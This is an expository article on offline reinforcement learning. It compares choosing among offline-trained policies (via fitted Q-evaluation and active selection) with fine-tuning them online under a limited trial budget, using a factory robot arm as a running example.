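# Online fine-tuning of offline-trained policies compared with selecting among them

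## Policies, logged data and the interaction budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Usually the system acts, receives a reward, adjusts the policy and acts again, often for millions of steps. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains the policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, without interacting with the robot, patient or website that the log describes. Engineers use it where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

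Offline training tends to leave practitioners with several policies and no firm knowledge of which is good. If they can run some trials in the real environment, they can use those trials for selection or refinement. Selection tests several candidates and deploys the best one unchanged. Refinement, also called online fine-tuning, trains a candidate further on data from the new trials. Both draw on the same limited number of trials, and they fail in different ways.

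Suppose a factory has a robot arm that moves parts from a tray into a bin, and a log of past runs, some by human operators and some by an older hand-written controller. Engineers have trained 16 policies on that log, and the factory allows them 160 real trials. The arm is invented, but the numbers follow *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which combined four algorithms with four settings (two batch sizes, two learning rates) to get 16 candidates. One set of its experiments, on simulated walking robots, allowed 160,000 steps of interaction, enough for 160 full runs of 1,000 steps. Pools can be much larger, and *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used up to 256 policies per task for a simulated arm.

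### States, actions and value

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the arm, a state is the position and speed of every joint together with the location of the part, and an action is a command to the motors. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A partially observed version of the definition covers cases where a camera can't capture everything relevant, such as how slippery the part is, but most of the theory uses the simpler, fully observed version.

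The value of a policy π is the total discounted reward to expect from running it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the expectation averages over everything that can vary between runs. If the arm earns a reward of 1 for putting a part in the bin and γ is 0.99, a part that lands at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the value and one that lands at step 200 adds about 0.13, so slower successes count for less. With γ set to 1 and one part per trial, the value is the success rate. The examples below use these settings.

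Because a policy's value is its expected return, measuring it takes repeated runs. Konyushkova and colleagues model the return of a single run as a noisy sample of the policy's true value. If a policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its success rate over ten trials has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so ten trials each will not reliably distinguish it from a policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A budget of 160 trials split evenly among 16 candidates allows only ten trials each.

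The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. It need not be a single program. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) allows it to be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control. Engineers usually have no written version of the policy, only the log, in which each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

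### Why value estimates fail outside the log

Most offline methods learn, alongside the policy, a function Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training pulls Q(s, a) towards a target,

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where s, a, r and the next state s′ all come from the log. The next action a′ does not. It is whatever the new policy would do in s′, and the log may contain no example of anyone doing it.

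Suppose the logged runs show the arm carrying the part to the bin either slowly or at medium speed, with success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. No run contains a fast swing, which would throw the part off the table nine times in ten. The network still produces an estimate for the fast swing, because a neural network outputs a number for any input. If that estimate is 0.9, training moves the policy towards the fast swing, because it has the highest estimate. The target for the step before the swing then uses 0.9 instead of 0.7, so that step is overestimated too, and the error spreads back through the whole run. If the estimate were 0.2, the policy would not move towards the fast swing and the error would not spread, so maximisation selects for errors that make an action look better than it is.

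A system that can act corrects an overestimate quickly, because it tries the swing, loses the part and lowers the estimate. Levine and colleagues identify the lack of that correction as one of the largest obstacles to offline training by this route. They reproduce a 2019 experiment in which soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, was trained on logs from a simulated running robot. The policy's real return rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger logs did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause is something other than ordinary overfitting. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, the usual stabilising tricks from online training reduce the overestimation only slightly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still traces overestimation to the gap between the behaviour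 policy and the learned one.

That gap is generally called distribution shift, and a log has good coverage of a policy when it contains the situations the policy would meet and the actions it would take. Shift also causes errors at run time, when the policy reaches states unlike those in the log. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result on imitation. Suppose the log gives the correct action for every state it contains, and the trained policy errs with probability ε on states like those. Over a run of H steps, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can put the arm in states unlike any in the log, where the error rate ε no longer holds. If the policy instead gathers states by acting and a teacher labels them, the bound grows only with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the first term is ten mistakes and the second is a tenth of one.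 This is an unusually clear argument for using some real interaction for training, but it assumes a teacher who knows the right action everywhere, and a real trial supplies only a reward.

### Pessimism

Offline methods use pessimism, which means they treat an action as worse than it looks if the log contains little data about it. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups these methods into families. Some keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, some learn deliberately low value estimates, and some train several models of the environment and penalise actions for which the models' predictions differ.

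Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shows the mechanism plainly. To the ordinary training error it adds a term

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

in which π is the new policy, π_β the behaviour policy and α a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Since training minimises the sum, the first part pushes down the estimates of actions that the new policy favours and the second pushes up the estimates of actions in the log. For the medium-speed carry the two pushes largely cancel. For the fast swing only the downward push exists. Kumar and colleagues prove that with α large enough the estimated value of the policy will, with high probability, not exceed its true value, and that the α required shrinks as the log grows. Their derivation assumes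 for simplicity that every action has some probability in the logged data, so the clean statement fits rare actions better than absent ones.

Pessimism penalises unfamiliar behaviour even when it is good. A fast swing with a firmer grip might have been the best policy, but the penalty would make it look worse than it is. Holding a policy close to a poor behaviour policy is even worse. Levine and colleagues describe a corridor task in which the logged behaviour nearly always steps left, away from the goal. A method that must match the logged frequencies cannot find the best policy there, but one that only rules out actions missing from the log can.

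### Many candidates, unknown quality

The engineers have to choose α, and they can't determine the right value from the log. If α is too small, the arm flings parts, and if it is too large, the arm copies its operators, including their bad habits. The engineers must also choose an algorithm, a learning rate, a batch size and when to stop training. The stopping point matters a good deal when returns can rise and then collapse. It is sensible to try many combinations, and because each one yields a policy, a single log produces a candidate pool.

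Policies can't be scored on held-back data as easily as models in ordinary supervised learning, because the held-back runs record only what the operators did and what followed, and a new policy would have acted differently. Off-policy evaluation methods try to estimate a policy's value from logs that another policy produced, but distribution shift hurts them for the same reason that it hurts training. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained 90 policies on logs of Atari games, varying only the number of training steps and the strength of the conservatism. A standard log-based estimate ranked the policies far from the correct order, even though nobody had designed the logs to be hard.

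Liu and colleagues also object that most papers on offline algorithms report results for the best setting, which was found by running the policies in the environment. An offline user cannot do this, so a factory that follows a published recipe should not count on the published score. Results also vary when the recipe is fixed. Bozkurt and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could significantly alter both the policy produced by offline training and how that policy changed during later fine-tuning.

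### Two uses of a real trial

Engineers have to run trials, which they can use either to measure a policy or to change it. To measure a policy, they run it unchanged, record the return and average over repetitions. To change it, they add the new transitions to the training data, and the algorithm updates the policy. The interaction budget is the total number of steps or episodes available for both uses.

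Returns collected during fine-tuning don't measure any single policy well, because the policy keeps changing and may try odd actions on purpose. Each round of Bozkurt and colleagues' procedure therefore uses 10,000 steps to fine-tune one policy and another 10,000 to measure the result, a requirement they list among the method's limitations. At that rate, the arm's 160 trials allow eight rounds, so at least eight of the 16 candidates will never get one.

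Successive fine-tuning steps from one candidate produce a lineage, a sequence of policies with its own rising or falling values. This alters what it means to choose well. The usual yardstick is simple regret, the gap in value between the policy finally chosen and the best one available. When selection is the only option, Konyushkova and colleagues write it as

$$\text{regret} = \mu_{k^*} - \mu_{\hat{k}}$$

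with μ for the value of a policy, k* for the best candidate and k̂ for the one recommended. If the best of the 16 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the engineers pick one that succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the regret is 5 points. Once refinement is possible, "the best one available" includes policies that do not exist yet. If one lineage would have reached 85 per cent within the budget, the same choice carries a regret of 20 points. Regret figures from selection studies and from refinement studies therefore measure different things, even on the same robot with the same log.

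Selection among policies also differs from best-of-n sampling, a common technique with language models in which a system draws n outputs from one model for the same request, scores them, and gives the user the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n chooses among outputs at every request and leaves the model unchanged, while selection among policies happens once and uses estimates of average performance over many situations. For the arm, best-of-n would mean sampling 16 motion plans from one policy at each attempt and executing the plan with the highest score. The sampler and scorer together still map observations to actions, so the combination is itself a policy and could join the pool of policies as a seventeenth candidate. Results on how much best-of-n improves single answers are not enough to decide whether to refine a policy or replace it.

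### Before release and during deployment

Engineers can fine-tune the arm's policy in a test cell before deployment or on the production line afterwards. In the test cell, only the final policy's performance matters. If fine-tuning ruins a lineage, the engineers lose some trials and perhaps damage a gripper, but they can go back to an earlier version. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, relate this problem to pure-exploration bandits, where the task is to identify the best of several options within a fixed number of tries and the rewards collected along the way do not matter.

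On the production line every action counts, so the natural measure is cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all runs. Suppose that a policy with a 70 per cent success rate drops to 40 per cent for its first 1,000 runs of fine-tuning and then settles at 85. In the test cell, that is a gain of 15 points if the budget allows enough runs. On the line, fine-tuning first loses 300 parts, and the arm needs another 2,000 runs at the higher rate to break even. This calculation also weights all failures equally, although throwing a part at a worker is more serious than most. For medical treatment, Levine and colleagues consider even a fully trained policy a difficult prospect for clinicians, and deploying a partially trained one out of the question.

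Evaluation can also happen during deployment. Konyushkova and colleagues mention recommender systems, where operators evaluate a policy on a small fraction of live user traffic. The policy stays fixed during such a test, but a bad policy still affects real users.

The two settings are easy to confuse because the literature uses "deploy" for both. Bozkurt and colleagues describe a standard pipeline in which engineers deploy the candidate with the highest estimate and keep fine-tuning it, but the regret that Bozkurt and colleagues aim to minimise depends only on the policy chosen at the end. A procedure can do very well by that measure and still be a bad one to run on a working robot arm, because the measure does not count the poor policies tried along the way.

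## Choosing among fixed candidates

Selecting from the log alone requires no trials. The engineers apply off-policy evaluation to each of the 16 candidates and install the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates were accurate, all 160 trials could be used for something else. But the estimates are often poor, and the engineers then need real trials to compensate for the errors.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

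The standard estimator is fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE. It learns a function q(s, a) for one fixed candidate, working backwards from the last step of a run. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, a run has H steps and q_H is zero, because no reward follows the end. For each earlier step h, the method fits

$$q_h = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D_h}\bigl(f(s,a) - r - q_{h+1}(s',\pi(s'))\bigr)^2$$

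where D_h holds the log entries for step h and π is the candidate. This is ordinary regression towards the same kind of target as in offline training, with the fixed candidate supplying the next action. After the last fit, the estimate of the candidate's value is q_0 at the starting state and the candidate's first action.

Suppose a trial of the arm consists of two decisions, how to grip the part and how fast to carry it. One candidate grips firmly and carries at medium speed. FQE fits the carrying step first. In the log, medium-speed carries after a firm grip succeed 70 per cent of the time, so q_1 for that action is 0.7. At the gripping step, nine in ten firm grips hold. Each of these gets a target of 0.7, even if the operator then carried the part slowly. The tenth drops the part and gets a target of 0. The average, 0.63, is the estimate. FQE can therefore use a run in which the operator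 made only one of the candidate's two choices, which a method that counted only matching runs would discard.

Another candidate grips firmly and makes the fast swing that is absent from the log. If the network again assigns 0.9 to that swing, this candidate's estimated success rate is 0.81 and it ranks first, although its real success rate is 0.09.

FQE avoids the maximisation that inflates estimates during offline training, because it does not search for the best action at each step. But the engineers reintroduce maximisation when they pick the highest of 16 estimates. If all 16 candidates were equally good and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate would on average be about 18 points too high. This would do no harm if the candidates were equally good, since any choice would be as good as another. In practice,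 the candidates that differ most from the log tend to have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to get a very high estimate by chance.

FQE can also diverge, with estimates that grow without limit as each fit feeds the next. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude any policy whose estimate exceeds the largest possible return by more than 100. They also had to fix the size of FQE's network in advance, because nobody has a good way to choose it from the log. This means that FQE, which is used to choose hyperparameters, has hyperparameters that must be chosen some other way. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) both address that problem.

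One score that takes less effort to compute is action error, the distance between a policy's actions and the logged ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a comparison over six checkpoints of Google robot policies in which low action error had a correlation of only 0.308 with success on the real robot. Success in a simulator built to match the robot's camera images had a correlation of 0.924, so engineers who have a simulator that good should probably use it before anything else in this section. Another score that is easy to compute comes from the critic, the Q function that offline training produced along with the policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies to hold buses at stops so that the gaps between them stay even, ranks its candidates by the critic's average value and then checks each in 100 simulated episodes. However, an error in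 the critic may have shaped the policy, and the same error then raises the policy's score. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents based on Digital-Twin MDP* (2026) refits the Q function with FQE to get less biased estimates.

### Why selection is as hard as evaluation

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy takes about as much data as evaluating the policies. This holds even though the engineers only need to know which policy is better, not that one succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 60.

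A selection method is sound, for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, if it returns a candidate within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Accurate evaluation is enough for sound selection, because if every candidate's value is estimated to within ε/2, the candidate with the highest estimate is within ε of the best. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so anyone who can select soundly can also evaluate accurately.

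To find the success rate of a policy π, engineers can add a choice on paper at the start of the task, either to end the run at once for a fixed payoff r or to start the original task. They then define two candidates, one that takes the payoff and one that declines it and follows π. The first has a value of exactly r, and the second has the value of π. Comparing them with a sound selector shows whether π has a value above or below r, within the tolerance. Because the engineers set r themselves, they need no new data from the robot and can reuse the same log for every comparison.

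Suppose the true success rate is 62 per cent and the tolerance is 2 points. With r at 50, the selector must return the policy, because the payoff would be 12 points worse, and the engineers conclude that the rate is at least 48. With r at 75, it must return the payoff, so they conclude that the rate is at most 77. With r at 62.5, it may return either, since they differ by only half a point, but the conclusion still holds to within 2 points. Each comparison halves the search interval. After six, the interval is less than 2 points wide, and its midpoint is within 3 points of the true rate. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, each of the six comparisons must fail with probability at most δ/6. Selection therefore cannot need far fewer episodes than evaluation on every task, because this procedure would then evaluate π with far fewer episodes than evaluation requires.

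Known limits on evaluation therefore carry over. For a task with A actions and H steps, Liu and colleagues show that any sound selection method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

logged episodes in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 4 actions and 10 steps, the numerator is 4⁹, or 262,144. A tolerance of 0.1, where a full success is worth 1, multiplies that by 100 and gives about 26 million episodes. At one episode a minute, a factory would need 50 years to record them.

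The task behind the bound is a combination lock, in which one action at each step leads onward and all others lead to a dead end with no reward. The onward action is the one the behaviour policy takes least often. Only the final state can give a reward, and the evaluator has to determine whether it does so with probability 1/2 or slightly less. With four actions per step, even a uniformly random behaviour policy makes nine correct choices in a row only once in 262,144 runs on average, and the other runs carry no information about the reward. The factor 1/ε² comes from the number of samples usually needed to tell two nearly fair coins apart.

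Despite the bound, selection can be easier than evaluation on some tasks. If all the candidates have the same value, for example, any choice is sound, but evaluation may still be very hard. The bound also doesn't describe a typical log, and FQE needs far less data when the log covers every candidate well and the function class suits the task. Finally, the bound applies only to logged data. In the lock task, a candidate that enters the correct combination reaches the final state on every run, so on the order of a hundred real trials would replace 26 million logged episodes.

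A better log does not always solve the problem. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2021) assumes that a helper who knows the class of possible tasks, but not which one is real, picks the best possible data in advance. The learner sees exact rewards and transition probabilities at each chosen point, as if from infinite data, and knows that values are a linear function of d known features. Some problems still require about (1/(1 − γ))^d data points, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, each additional feature multiplies that number by 100.

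The trouble comes from bootstrapping, which defines a value through the value of the next state. It can't come from extrapolating from noisy data, since there is no noise. Each data point gives one equation, in the features of the current state and action minus γ times the next features. If the next features equal the current ones divided by γ, the difference is zero and the point is uninformative. Zanette also shows that in some of these tasks, an algorithm that can choose each query after seeing earlier answers easily finds a near-optimal policy. The log falls short in those tasks because its queries can't respond to earlier answers, and more logging under a plan fixed in advance doesn't change that.

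### Selection from real logs

The Atari games are a better guide than worst cases to how selection performs on ordinary data. FQE misranked the 90 policies there, and Liu and colleagues ran it on five different evaluation datasets for each policy.

They then measured how much bad scores hurt selection. From the stored training data of an online learner, they drew a million transitions each for Breakout and Seaquest, trained candidates on half and used the other half for selection. Neither FQE nor their own method, IBES, consistently beat a random choice. IBES picks the candidate whose Q function comes closest to satisfying the equation that the optimal Q function satisfies exactly. Its hyperparameters are easier to tune than FQE's because its inner step is a regression with fixed targets, so they can be set with ordinary held-out data. But IBES works only when one of the candidates has a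 nearly correct Q function. A Q function 100 times too large still ranks the right actions highest in every state, but IBES would reject it in favor of a worse policy whose Q values are closer to the correct scale. Among Breakout policies from early in training, IBES tended to pick those with the fewest training steps, probably because their Q values were small and so were their errors.

Results were better on two small control problems, Acrobot and Cartpole, where Liu and colleagues could ensure that the logged data covered the candidate policies. When FQE failed there, it was often because it badly overestimated one policy and put it at the top of an otherwise reasonable ranking. Using IBES to choose among FQE's top ten policies worked better overall than either method alone.

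That pattern favours producing a shortlist instead of a single winner, and some recent work does this explicitly. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) gives each of 19 advertising policies an upper and a lower bound, adjusted for how well the log supports the estimate. It eliminates 17 policies because their upper bounds fall below the highest lower bound, including some that looked like improvements on current practice. That leaves the policy with the highest lower bound and one unresolved rival. A plain ranking would have picked the same winner but would not have shown that the rival deserved a live test. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the same elimination rule with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so an analyst can check the results daily and stop whenever one policy is left. It covers contextual bandits, tasks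 in which each decision earns its reward at once and has no effect on later situations, so the exponential growth with the number of steps doesn't arise. The framework for enterprise agents also makes a shortlist by ranking policies with FQE, then tests the top few online.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim for using logs alone. The method trains an ensemble of environment models on the log and runs the policy in each one. The median return estimates the policy's value, and the spread indicates how far to trust that estimate. On simulated robots, Fellows and colleagues report an average error less than a quarter of FQE's. A companion method for tuning other algorithms matched or beat a bandit that used online trials. Neither result conflicts with the lower bound, because a simulated robot follows regular physics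 that a model can learn from partial data, whereas the reward in the lock's final state could be anything. These results don't establish whether the advantage holds on a task with abrupt, rarely logged failures, such as a part slipping out of a gripper, and the spread won't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### Active offline policy selection

Real trials are noisy but avoid distribution shift. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova and colleagues combine these trials with estimates from logged data, and after each trial they choose which policy to run next.

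They model the unknown values of the K candidates as a Gaussian process, which here means that the values have a joint normal distribution. If two values have a high covariance, a good or bad result for one policy also changes the prediction for the other. The covariance comes from a kernel,

$$\mathcal{K}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \sigma_k^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\bar d(\pi_1,\pi_2)}{\ell}\right)$$

where d̄ is the average distance between the actions that the two policies choose in the same states. Konyushkova and colleagues compute it on 1,000 states drawn at random from the log. The numbers σ_k and ℓ set the overall scale and how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the method fits both to the data. Computing the kernel requires no trials, because the engineers only have to ask each policy what it would do.

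The model treats each log-based estimate as a noisy observation of the policy's value and weights it by its precision. A single success-or-failure trial has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points. If log-based estimates have an error of 20 points, each counts as much as about six trials (50²/20²).

To choose the next policy, the method computes an upper confidence bound for each candidate,

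$$u_k = m_k + \sqrt{\beta\,\Sigma_{kk}}$$

in which m_k is the predicted value and Σ_kk its variance, and runs the policy with the highest bound. Konyushkova and colleagues set √β to 5, so the bound is the prediction plus five standard deviations. Any setting from 1 to 7 worked about equally well. At the end they recommend the policy with the highest m_k, without the margin.

A small case shows the update. Three arm policies have predicted success rates of 70, 66 and 60 per cent after the log-based estimates, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Policies A and B act much alike, with a covariance of 80 against variances of 100. Policy C resembles neither. A has the highest bound, so the engineers run it 25 times, and it succeeds ten times, or 40 per cent. The average of 25 trials has a variance s² of 2,500/25, or 100. The prediction for B changes by

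$$\frac{\Sigma_{AB}}{\Sigma_{AA}+s^2}\,(\bar r_A - m_A) = \frac{80}{100+100}\,(40-70) = -12$$

where r̄_A is the observed average. For A itself the fraction is 100/200, so its prediction drops by 15. The variances shrink too, by 100²/200 for A and 80²/200 for B.

| Policy | Prediction before | Bound before | Prediction after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 ± 10 | 120 | 55 ± 7.1 | 90 |
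| B | 66 ± 10 | 116 | 54 ± 8.2 | 95 |
| C | 60 ± 10 | 110 | 60 ± 10 | 110 |

The bounds exceed 100 per cent because the normal distribution has no upper limit, but only their order matters. The engineers test C next. Without the kernel, B would still have a bound of 116, and the engineers would run their next trials on B, a near copy of a policy that had just done badly.

The weak point is the assumption behind the kernel that policies that take similar actions earn similar returns. Two robot-arm policies could agree in 99 states out of 100 and differ only in when they open the gripper. Their success rates would be far apart even though the average distance between them was tiny. As future work, Konyushkova and colleagues suggest measuring similarity on the most informative states.

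### What the trials added

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks: nine from a standard suite of moving bodies and manipulators, four with a robot arm controlled from camera images, and three Atari games. They randomly drew pools of 50 candidates for the nine suite tasks and 200 for the others, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They scaled regret so that 1 equals the gap between the task's best and worst policies.

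The study compared the active method with two common practices, picking the candidate with the highest FQE estimate and testing all candidates equally often. On average over each group of tasks, equal testing did worse than FQE at every budget studied. A hundred runs spread over 200 candidates leave half of them untested, and in many tasks the returns from one policy varied as much as the true values varied between policies. The active method overtook FQE after a few runs. On the robot-arm tasks, it cut FQE's regret by more than half within 100 runs, compared with the around 8,000 runs it takes to learn such a task online.

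The active method did at least as well as both alternatives on 14 of the 16 tasks. On the other two, FQE was already so good that trials could improve little on it. FQE did worst on a peg-insertion task, where it overestimated every policy from one training algorithm and ended with a regret of 0.88, close to that of the worst possible choice. The active method did much better there, but its regret on the two insertion tasks in that suite stayed higher than elsewhere, since nearly all runs of all policies scored close to zero.

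Removing one component at a time showed that each contributed. Log-based estimates helped in every comparison, and the kernel helped in 11 of 12. Choosing the next policy by upper confidence bound generally beat choosing evenly. Without the kernel, however, the method using this bound had to try each of the 200 policies in turn, and regret stayed high until it had. With the full method, increasing the pool from 25 candidates to 200 barely mattered, because the larger pool was hardly more diverse. The benefit of log-based estimates depends on the estimator. Some alternatives to FQE ranked policies in roughly the reverse of the correct order, and the method would have done better without them.

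The trials also used bad policies less often. On the moving-body tasks, 1.3 per cent of runs used a policy from the worst tenth, compared with 12 per cent when all policies were tested equally, starting from the same estimates. These figures don't measure how much damage a bad policy could do. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that safety controls in the hardware stop a dangerous run early.

Each experiment on a real robot used 20 of 36 policies for stacking objects of different shapes. Each evaluation consisted of one attempt with each of five groups of objects. FQE's estimates correlated strongly with true returns (0.842), which is hard to reconcile with the Atari results unless coverage differs greatly between the two. The active method still reached a lower regret than FQE in fewer than 200 evaluations, although its results varied widely between repetitions.

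They then took the best of the 36 and looked at 69 checkpoints, snapshots of the policy saved during its training. The Gaussian process predicted the value of each from the evaluations already done. The engineers had to test only the five checkpoints chosen using these predictions, and all five beat the existing policy on the robot, by 1.55 to 4.95 per cent. The gains are small and reported without error bars, but it is encouraging that all five were positive.

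Later studies also choose the test conditions. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) fits one model across policies and tasks and accounts for the resources each experiment requires. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses 100 real trials to test chosen combinations of camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Testing specific conditions may matter more to a factory than a better average, since a policy that works at one table height and fails at another can still have a respectable success rate.

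### How the budget changes the answer

The number of trials also affects which candidates are worth training. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting expected online performance, the average value of the best policy found when an engineer draws B of an algorithm's policies at random and tests them:

$$\theta_B = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(V_1,\dots,V_B)\right]$$

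Suppose one algorithm produces policies that succeed 40, 60 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on its settings, and a second always produces policies that succeed 60 per cent of the time. With a budget of one policy, the second algorithm is better, because a random policy from the first succeeds 56.7 per cent of the time on average. If the budget allows two random draws, which may repeat, the better of the first algorithm's two policies averages 63.3 per cent, which makes the first algorithm the better choice.

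Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found such reversals in published results. For a simulated hopping robot, they compared conservative Q-learning with behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the actions in the log. The expected returns were:

| Policies tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 |

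An engineer who can test at most four policies is better off with behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged data, although reporting only the best result would show conservative Q-learning far ahead. Behavioural cloning had only three settings to try, so its score stops at 2179, and conservative Q-learning still scores below that after four tests. Conservative Q-learning had ten times as many settings, which might seem to explain its final lead, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave every algorithm the same number in three further domains, covering energy management, finance and industrial control. Behavioural cloning remained competitive there when only a few policies could be tested.

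The best way to choose which policies to test also depended on how many tests were allowed. With few tests, random choice was competitive with FQE and sometimes beat every other method. Preferring policies whose actions were closest to those in the log often did reasonably well too. This preference limits how much the chosen policy can improve on the operators, but it avoids the fast swing.

Their budget limits the number of policies tested, not the number of runs, and they treat a policy's value as known once it has been tested. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that testing reveals a policy's true value. Each test returns the score of one episode, and a bandit using upper confidence bounds divides the episodes among eight policies drawn from a set of 20. This is closer to the factory's position, where 160 trials could be spread over 160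 policies, too thinly to be useful, or used to test four policies well. The paper also distinguishes selection before deployment from selection afterwards, in which operators switch among fixed candidates as live results come in.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches among five candidate policies within a single run, based on the current state. It used more than one candidate in each of its 12 task settings. On one walking task, the combination performed as well as or slightly better than the candidate it chose most often.

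A factory that installs one candidate unchanged can do no better than the best of the 16. Konyushkova and colleagues note that their method uses each new trajectory only as a noisy measurement of a policy's value. A trajectory also records the states the policy reached and what happened there, and they suggest using that record to improve the log-based estimates, the kernel "or policies themselves". They left this out to keep the statistics clean and limit computation. Bozkurt and colleagues later took up the last suggestion by selecting and refining policies under one budget.

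## Fine-tuning an offline policy online

Fine-tuning can produce a policy that outperforms all 16 candidates. However, the policy's performance often drops at first, and sometimes it never recovers.

### One fine-tuning step

Most fine-tuning methods are actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that estimates Q(s, a). Offline training usually provides the initial version of both.

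A step begins with the arm acting. The current policy picks an action, usually with some randomness, and the program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer. It then draws a small random batch B from the buffer and updates the critic:

$$\min_Q\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in B}\bigl(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\bigr)^2,\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

This is the same regression as in offline training, except that the batch now contains the policy's own recent behaviour. Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which stops the target from moving with every update. Finally, the program updates the policy. In soft actor-critic (SAC), the rule is

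$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\in B,\ a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first term moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. The second rewards randomness, so a larger τ means more exploration. The new policy then collects the next transitions.

Newer methods keep this loop and change its parts. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Khan, Nahim and Ju, 2026) describes a method that collects transitions, updates two critics on a mixture of new and logged data, and then updates the policy with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. On one Atari-style game, replacing the reference with the current policy every 500 policy updates gave higher returns than replacing it at every update or never replacing it.

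In this loop, rewards affect the policy only through the critic. If the critic ranks two actions wrongly, the next policy update makes the worse one more likely.

### Why performance falls before it rises

Suppose the arm is holding a part and can either carry it to the bin or toss it. Carrying takes another 100 steps and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Tossing ends the run at once and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The log contains many carries and no tosses. Pessimistic training has left the estimates at 0.30 for the carry and 0.10 for the toss. Both are too low but in the right order, so the arm carries the part.

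During fine-tuning, exploration produces ten tosses, and four of them succeed. A toss ends the run, so its target is simply the reward, and its estimate rises to about 0.40. The target for the carry is the estimate for the next step of the carry, which is also about 0.30. Real rewards correct the last step of the carry first, and the correction then has to work its way back through the other 99. Until it arrives, the toss looks better:

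| Stage | Estimate for carry | Estimate for toss | Preferred action | Its real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.10 | Carry | 70% |
| After ten tosses | 0.30 | 0.40 | Toss | 40% |
| After the correction arrives | 0.70 | 0.40 | Carry | 70% |

The switch also slows the recovery, because an arm that mostly tosses parts produces few carries to learn from.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a policy trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and then fine-tuned on a simulated pick-and-place task. The critic's average estimate over the log was far below the true returns. When fine-tuning began, the estimates jumped and the success rate collapsed. The policy recovered while the estimates were reaching the right scale. Three other offline algorithms started from a similar return of about half the maximum and improved slowly.

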